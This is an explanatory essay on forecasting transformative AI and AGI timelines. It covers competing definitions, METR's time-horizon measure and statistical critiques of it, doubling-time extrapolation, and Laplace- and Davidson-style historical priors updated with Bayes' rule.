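# Extrapolation and Uncertainty in Forecasts of Transformative AI

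## What is being forecast, and what has and has not been observed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting platforms publish estimates of when it will arrive, called "timelines", which range from the next few years into the next century. Nobody has yet observed its arrival, so forecasters must reason from existing AI systems or from the history of other technologies.

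The forecasts cover several events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. The automation of AI research is narrower, requiring only that AI do the work of the people who build it. Forecasters care about it because of recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems. If that loop makes progress accelerate dramatically, the result is an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely they found the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, the loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer in 2023 was 41–60%, the same band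 as in 2016 and 2022.

### One word, several events

Forecasts of "AGI" may refer to different things. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this with test batteries that psychologists developed for people, covering ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The score excludes physical skill and specialised professional knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A model could therefore do very well on the first paper's tests and still be unable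 to do jobs that require years of specialised experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues also give separate names to two kinds of AI that others include under AGI. "Recursive AI" runs the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Either could come before or after AGI, so a forecaster can give an early date for one and a late date for another without contradiction.

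The survey by Grace and colleagues shows how much this matters. It asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when there would be "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years, and the researchers do not know what causes it. One of their guesses is that respondents took full automation to require that employers actually adopt the machines, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". This is a good guess, because Sarma and colleagues, who were reviewing the survey professionally,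 also describe the question as requiring economic deployment. Even when the definition is fixed, the answers depend on how the question is asked. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away when the survey asked for the probability by given years, but 17 years away when it asked for the year matching a given probability.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

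Some researchers would rather drop the term "AGI". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that most definitions of AGI wrongly use human cognition as the model of generality, since human cognition is not general, and recommends measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the term in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by using an "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to recognise than "general intelligence", but it covers only coding.

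In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defends the vague terms. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. From below, "inside the cloud" is a useful idea, and the hikers pack ropes because of it, but once the mist thickens they cannot say at which step they entered. For his own forecasts, he picks a threshold by its consequences: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

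### Whether AGI is already here

Ord thinks it is already unclear whether AGI has arrived, because some scholars hold that it exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they require breadth across domains and depth within them, but not mastery of every field, since no person has that. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving; and revolutionary discovery. They concluded that language models had already reached the first two tiers and that few humans ever reach the third.

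Critics attacked the definition more than the evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the claim depends on redefining AGI, which he said has historically meant robust competence in unfamiliar settings. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed to an inconsistency in the argument. AGI is first defined as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which makes humans the standard, but the demand for bodily skills is then dismissed as bias towards humans.

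Ord sets a somewhat higher standard for AGI than the *Nature* paper does but grants that the matter is debatable. The choice of definition matters a great deal when reading forecasts. "AGI by 2030" has already come true by one published standard, but by the survey's "full automation" standard it would be about 86 years ahead of the experts' middle estimate. The claim that no AGI exists yet is true only under the more demanding definitions.

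### What people have seen by the end of 2026

AI agents (programs that carry out long chains of work on their own) now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this ability with a measure called the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Agents often manage far larger projects when a computer can easily check the result, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It has also settled famous problems in mathematics, and results of that importance arguably belong in the third tier of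 the *Nature* argument.

Nobody has observed AI research that runs without people or measured a doubling in the world's rate of scientific progress. The closest evidence for either comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to on well-defined tasks. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualifier "on well-defined tasks". The qualifier matters because faster gains at one firm on tasks with clear answers are a much narrower result than faster scientific progress worldwide. Outsiders also cannot check much of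 the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The boundary of "automated AI research" is also already becoming unclear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

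### Dates as distributions

A forecaster who does not know the date can still assign probabilities to possible dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides the version current in early 2026 by American presidential term: 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later.

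People commonly summarize the whole distribution by its mode, median or 80% interval. Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely date, was 2028, although he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, with half the probability on either side, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, with a tenth of the probability before it and a tenth after it.

These numbers lie far apart because the distribution is skewed to the right. An arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late, so the curve rises steeply and then declines over decades. The mode is the year where the curve is highest. The year by which half of the total probability has accumulated is later, and the year by which nine tenths has accumulated is much later. If Kokotajlo moved the whole of his last 24% into the twenty-second century, his mode and median would not change, but the upper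 end of his interval would move later by half a century or more. A headline that gives only one year for such a forecast leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

Whether to trust the stated percentages depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she announced a 70% chance. Similarly, eight in ten of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true answer. Weather forecasts can be checked every day, but Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. With a one-off event, the most important forecast can be checked only when it is too late for the result to help.

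### Inside and outside the data

The width of a forecast interval depends on which sources of uncertainty the forecaster includes. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles about every five months, and we want to know when it will be 64 times higher, which takes six doublings. If the doubling time could be anything from four to six months, the answer is 24 to 36 months from now. This range reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form at all. For example, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the measure would reach the target after about 23 months. Or growth might level off at fifty times the present value, in which case it would never reach the target. Both outcomes fall outside the range, and estimating the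 doubling time more carefully would not change that.

Modeling choices affect measurements of current AI systems as well as forecasts. Human experts' times on METR's test tasks are noisy, and the estimated time horizons depend on how that noise is handled. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that one way of correcting for it could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and that it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

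The gap between the two kinds of doubt widens as a forecast moves away from the data. Interpolation estimates a value between observations, and extrapolation estimates one beyond them. Imagine a parent who measures a child on every birthday from the fourth to the tenth. The heights climb from 102 to 138 centimetres along a nearly straight line, six centimetres a year, with a typical scatter of one centimetre. The standard error for a new measurement at age x₀, meaning the typical size of the prediction's miss, is

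s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the scatter, n the number of measurements, xᵢ the ages at which the parent measured and x̄ their average. At seven and a half the line gives 123 centimetres, with an 80% interval of about 1.6 centimetres either way, and the child will very likely oblige. At thirty it gives 258 centimetres, with an 80% interval from roughly 251 to 265.

The formula widened the interval because a small error in the slope adds up over twenty years, but it has no term for the chance that children stop growing. The standard error is calculated from seven birthdays and the assumption of a straight line, so it is valid at age thirty only if the line still holds then. An AI trend that doubles at a steady rate is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the same formula applied to it also omits the chance that the trend stops.

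More data of the same kind can make the average forecast, or the slope of a trend line, more precise and still leave the date very uncertain. When Grace and colleagues plotted their 2023 survey beside the one from 2022, the confidence band around the average forecast was narrower. They warned that this was because the larger sample had made the estimate of the average more precise, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

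Forecasters disagree about how to handle the uncertainty that the formula leaves out. Some extrapolate the measured trends anyway, because these are the most direct evidence about AI and have held up for years. Others start from historical priors, based on how often comparable inventions or upheavals have occurred in a given span of time, and adjust them in response to news about AI. Ord and others who share his view use very wide distributions, with substantial probability both on arrival within a few years and on arrival decades away. A last group declines to give probabilities because they think the evidence cannot justify one number over another.

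## The case for extrapolating measured trends

Forecasters who extrapolate do not need a theory of why AI improves. Progress depends on how many chips companies buy, how much good data they have, which algorithms their researchers find and how well their engineers make these work together. Nobody can forecast each of these factors and combine the forecasts with much confidence. A measured trend in what AI systems can do already reflects the effects of all these factors, including any that nobody has identified.

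Such a trend can stay steady while its causes change. Suppose ability is a product of several inputs, each raised to some power. The logarithm of ability is then a weighted sum of the logarithms of the inputs, and it rises in a straight line as long as the weighted growth rates add up to the same total. One input can slow down without bending the line if another speeds up, and companies make this more likely by moving money and people to whatever is working. Around 2019, language models improved mainly because developers trained larger ones on more text. Since 2024, much of the gain has come from reinforcement learning that rewards models for answers a computer can check. A detailed model of the earlier technique would have left out reinforcement learning. However, the total growth rate can change, and the trend itself doesn't show when an important input is about to run out.

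A trend can also be checked, because every new AI model adds a data point. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited a causal argument for very fast progress. He had found it reasonably compelling that companies' large increases in reinforcement learning would speed up progress, perhaps leading to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Extrapolating from that gives about an hour and a half by August if the horizon doubles every seven months, or nearly two and a half hours if it doubles every four. Both figures are much closer to GPT-5's horizon than eight hours is.

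### How METR measures a time horizon

AI forecasters cite the time horizon more than any other trend. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a judgement that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) because scores on AI tests were rising fast and it was unclear what they meant in practice. METR's post of the same name (2025) justifies measuring task length on the grounds that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

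METR starts from a collection of tasks. The January 2026 version, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For example, training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

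METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where no usable human time exists, an expert estimates it. Each AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its passes and fails:

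p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the task's length, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each AI. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

t_q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

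Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. The curve then gives it an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. A 12-hour time horizon is therefore not a hard limit, since doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance of success by only ten percentage points.

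The last step is to plot log h against each leading model's release date and draw a straight line through the points:

log₂ h = a + D/d

where D is the release date, a is a constant and d is the doubling time. The straight line is an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so nothing in the method pushes the points into line.

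The result measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. The result also does not mean that an AI has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, like a contractor on the first day, and an employee who knows the code would often be much quicker.

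### Seven months or four

METR's original data showed a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent models have improved faster, and the change of task collection in January 2026 made the speedup look larger. The ranges in brackets are METR's 95% intervals.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
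| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the long-run figure in the last column relies partly on their old horizons.

The middle row shows how much the slope depends on the tasks. With the new collection, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering early estimates and raising later ones makes the trend line steeper, and progress since 2023 now looked about 20% faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is natural when tasks are added without a rigid rule for choosing them. The new trend is also based on fewer models, though most of them appear in the old one.

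A forecaster therefore has to choose a slope, and that choice matters more than the exact horizon of any one model. For example, going from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to one working month, or 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 196 days, AI reaches that horizon in February 2028. At 131 days per doubling the date is June 2027, and at 89 days it is January 2027. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only six hours, each date is later by one doubling, which is between three and six and a half months.

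Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, relied on this point when he answered critics in a January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons, and that he had no idea whether the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In his view, the numbers that mattered were the slope and the date it implied for one-month tasks, which the paper had put at 2030. He is right about which numbers matter, but 2030 now looks too late, because even the slow seven-month doubling time, starting from Opus 4.6, gives 2028.

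The long-run slope has more data behind it and has survived more changes of technique, but the recent slope reflects the techniques that companies now use and has so far predicted better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

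### What the error range covers

METR publishes a 95% interval with each horizon. Its software randomly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the AI's attempts, leaving some out and repeating others, and then fits the curve again. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR included and on luck in individual attempts. For Opus 4.6, it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Every resample uses the same human times and the same formula, so errors in either do not widen the interval.

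The Opus 4.6 estimate shows how much these omissions can matter. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found that its software had been penalising steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Alexander Barry then reviewed the remaining choices in a note for METR. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a cautious analyst might leave them out in case a model had seen them in training. Doing so changes the horizon by 5–10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it cut the estimate to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks that the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

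The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve, sometimes in odd ways. Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. A logistic curve implies almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a few occur, the fitted curve has to slope more gently and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, failures on five-minute tasks add hours to the horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

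Many of the human task times are also experts' estimates rather than measurements. Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29%, and it is far higher among long tasks. METR estimates that 31 of its tasks take eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Barry found that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled "16 hours" could easily take a person five. These errors do not cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest labels are disproportionately ones that someone overestimated. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models. When Barry corrected for this noise and left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was about five hours and 20 minutes, at the bottom of the published interval. He warned against relying on the exact number, because the correction is itself an extrapolation.

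Estimates for the same model have ranged from about five hours to 14.5 hours, with no change in what it can do. Most of Barry's alternatives lower the 50% figure, and I think the headline horizons from early 2026 are more likely too high than too low for METR's kind of task.

One correction instead raises the time horizons. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, but a task that some professionals fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted those failures and found horizons 28–47% higher.

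By spring, the best models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours and said that measurements in this range were too weak to extrapolate from.

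Measurement error affects the slope much less than the individual values. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, log h shifts by the same amount at every date, so the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could, however, shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

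An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and this is harder to rule out. Kwa passed on a colleague's worry that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low. ErnestScribbler similarly suggested that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but could not test this without more data. However, the error would have to be very large to change the slope much. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 138 days. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 is 40% lower and GPT-4's figure is correct, the doubling time becomes 153 days.

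### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

On METR's chart, going from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI. METR's formula assumes that they are, because it makes the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The two statisticians replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, which all the AIs share:

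log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is a given AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Using METR's results for 26 AIs, they found that f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

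To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the curves nearly coincide.

This probably helps explain why GPT-4's horizon was so unstable. Both 8.5 and 3.6 minutes lie in the flat stretch, where a tiny difference in measured ability becomes a large difference in minutes.

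Despite this finding, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted α, the ability score, on a suitably stretched scale, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability whose labels in minutes are somewhat wrong in the middle. On this reading, AIs' log-odds of success on any given task have risen fairly steadily over time.

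A forecaster who turns ability back into task length, as in "one-month tasks by 2027", must assume both that ability will keep growing and that f will keep its shape for tasks far longer than any in the data, none of which exceeded 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect f to keep its shape. AI will reach month-long tasks earlier than forecast if they are hardly more difficult for it than week-long ones, and later if f becomes steeper, even with ability still growing at the old rate. METR's intervals do not cover this structural uncertainty.

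METR had conceded part of the statistical point before the paper appeared. Kwa wrote in January that a flexible curve would be better than the logistic one for estimating success rates other than 50%. He gave practical reasons for keeping the logistic curve: people can understand it, there were too few tasks to fit more parameters, and METR's analysis already runs about 300,000 fits. In March, Barry fitted a separate flexible curve to each AI, but these predicted no better than the logistic curves. Nguyen and Fithian think their version succeeded because it pools the data by having all the AIs share one curve.

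### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR has since extended the time-horizon measure to tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours, that rate gives one-month tasks around the middle of 2027, close to the June 2027 date extrapolated from Opus 4.6 using the 131-day doubling time. The agreement is encouraging for extrapolators, particularly because METR changed the tasks between the two estimates.

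The update also includes work that needs judgement, on which AI models did much worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the steep recent trend may apply mainly to such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

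METR responds to the complaint that its tasks are too tidy by arguing that other kinds of work show similar exponential growth from a different starting level. Kwa put the horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. If the growth rates are the same, even a gap this large only means that computer use reaches a given horizon later than software does. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, or a little under two years at 131 days each.

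The writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more ways than messiness. But if Naam is right about the growth rates, forecasters cannot apply METR's trend to ordinary research work by adding a fixed two-year delay, because the delay gets longer every year.

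## The case for starting from history: priors and reference classes

Extrapolating a trend gives a date for AGI only if the forecaster knows where on the trend AGI lies, which METR's chart does not show. Forecasters who start from history do not need to know this. They first estimate a probability from how long people have been trying to build AGI and how often comparable efforts succeed, and only then consider what current AI systems can do. That initial probability is called a prior, and the set of comparable past cases is called a reference class.

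Counting past successes does not work for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth. If each year since then counts as a try, there have been 70 tries and no AGI, which gives a probability of zero. The same method would have given every invention a probability of zero until it appeared.

### Laplace's rule of succession

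The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the reverse of this problem. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and began with a uniform prior, meaning that he regarded all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Now let each year of AI research be a trial. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

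∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing that by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that, after n failures, the next m years will fail as well, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in those m years is whatever remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. For the next year alone, it is 1/72. Each failure makes a high annual probability of success less believable, so the estimate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

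The rule works badly at the start. Before any research, when n is zero, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. The chance for the first ten years is 99% if each trial lasts a month and 83% if it lasts two years.

After 70 years without AGI, the length of a trial hardly matters. Monthly trials give a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next decade, and two-year trials give 12.2%. But the 50% chance assigned to the first trial still matters, because only the failures since then have lowered the estimate. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take a long time should now have an estimate below 12%.

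### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, Tom Davidson kept Laplace's method but changed its starting point. He calls the results "semi-informative priors" because they include some general knowledge about how long hard research takes. The main input is the "first-trial probability", the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. If this is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures becomes

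m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With N at 300, the same 70 years of failure give a 10/379 chance, or 2.6%, of success in the next decade. The formula gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so choosing a first-year probability of 1/300 means assuming that in 1956 AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

The formula also assumes a rate at which failures should lower the estimate. In general, the chance for the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v), where v is what Davidson calls the number of "virtual successes". A small v suits a forecaster who is very unsure how hard AGI is and so should learn a lot from each failure. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the simpler formula above sets v to 1.

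To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 major advances that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate of the annual chance was 1/300, though an optimist could justify 1/50. Technologies that transform work and society are rarer. Assuming that history contains two of them, he put the annual chance of AGI below 1/130. The best data came from the research group AI Impacts, which had found that mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance of solving a notable open conjecture each year. Davidson considered this the least relevant class because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He also checked that his method would not predict too many inventions when applied to every ambitious technology now under development, which suggested staying below 1/100.

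Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. The table shows how much the choice matters when each trial is a calendar year. The figures for forecasts made in 2020 are his, and the rest follow from the formula.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | AGI by 2036, if none by 2020 | AGI by 2036, if none by 2026 |
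|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The first-trial probability affects the estimate more than any other input. When it is 1/300 and failures are counted from 1956, the estimate is 4.2%. Counting from 2000 instead raises that to only 4.8%, and counting from 1650 lowers it to 2.3%. Keeping the 1956 start but using half a virtual success lowers it to 3.6%.

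The long record of failure matters less than people tend to assume. If the annual chance of AGI starts at 1/300, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower it to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. So a sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance because "they have been trying for ages" is relying mostly on a prior belief that AGI is extremely hard.

Calendar years have a weakness as trials because they give 1956, when the field was tiny, the same weight as a year when thousands of people worked on AI. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the American research workforce as a whole, so trials were accumulating unusually fast. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

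His third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation, or "compute", that anyone had used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase then counts as about 231 trials, and developers were increasing compute very quickly. This helped raise the central estimate to 15%. The estimate also rose because Davidson gave half the weight to models in which serious attempts began only recently, when computers became powerful enough to imitate a brain. In those models, most of the earlier failures are weak evidence.

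To combine the versions, he gave each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and put the last 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that made AGI likely by 2020. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/10 and 94% if it is 1/1000. After those failures, the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%, so the most optimistic version counts for little.

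Davidson's final estimate, from data up to 2020, was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. The 1% comes from a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with no weight on compute, and the 18% from a first-trial probability of 1/100 with most of the weight on a start in 2000. He set the weights by intuition and expected others using the method to get different answers.

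### Adding what AI can now do

Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly note with the number of researchers, the amount of compute and the news that AGI had not arrived. This person would not know that AI can hold a conversation or write software. The main objection to the method is that it leaves out this evidence, which many people consider the most important.

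Because of this omission, the method counts the years from 2020 to 2025 as evidence against AGI by 2036, although AI improved enormously in that time. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI had not met that standard by 2025, and when Davidson assumed in advance that it would not, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

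His reply is that the result is a prior, which forecasters should update with whatever else they know. Bayes' rule shows how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it does not. Suppose someone starts from a probability of 4.6% and thinks this ratio is 20 for the progress since 2020. Their odds rise from 0.048 to 0.96, which is a probability of 49%.

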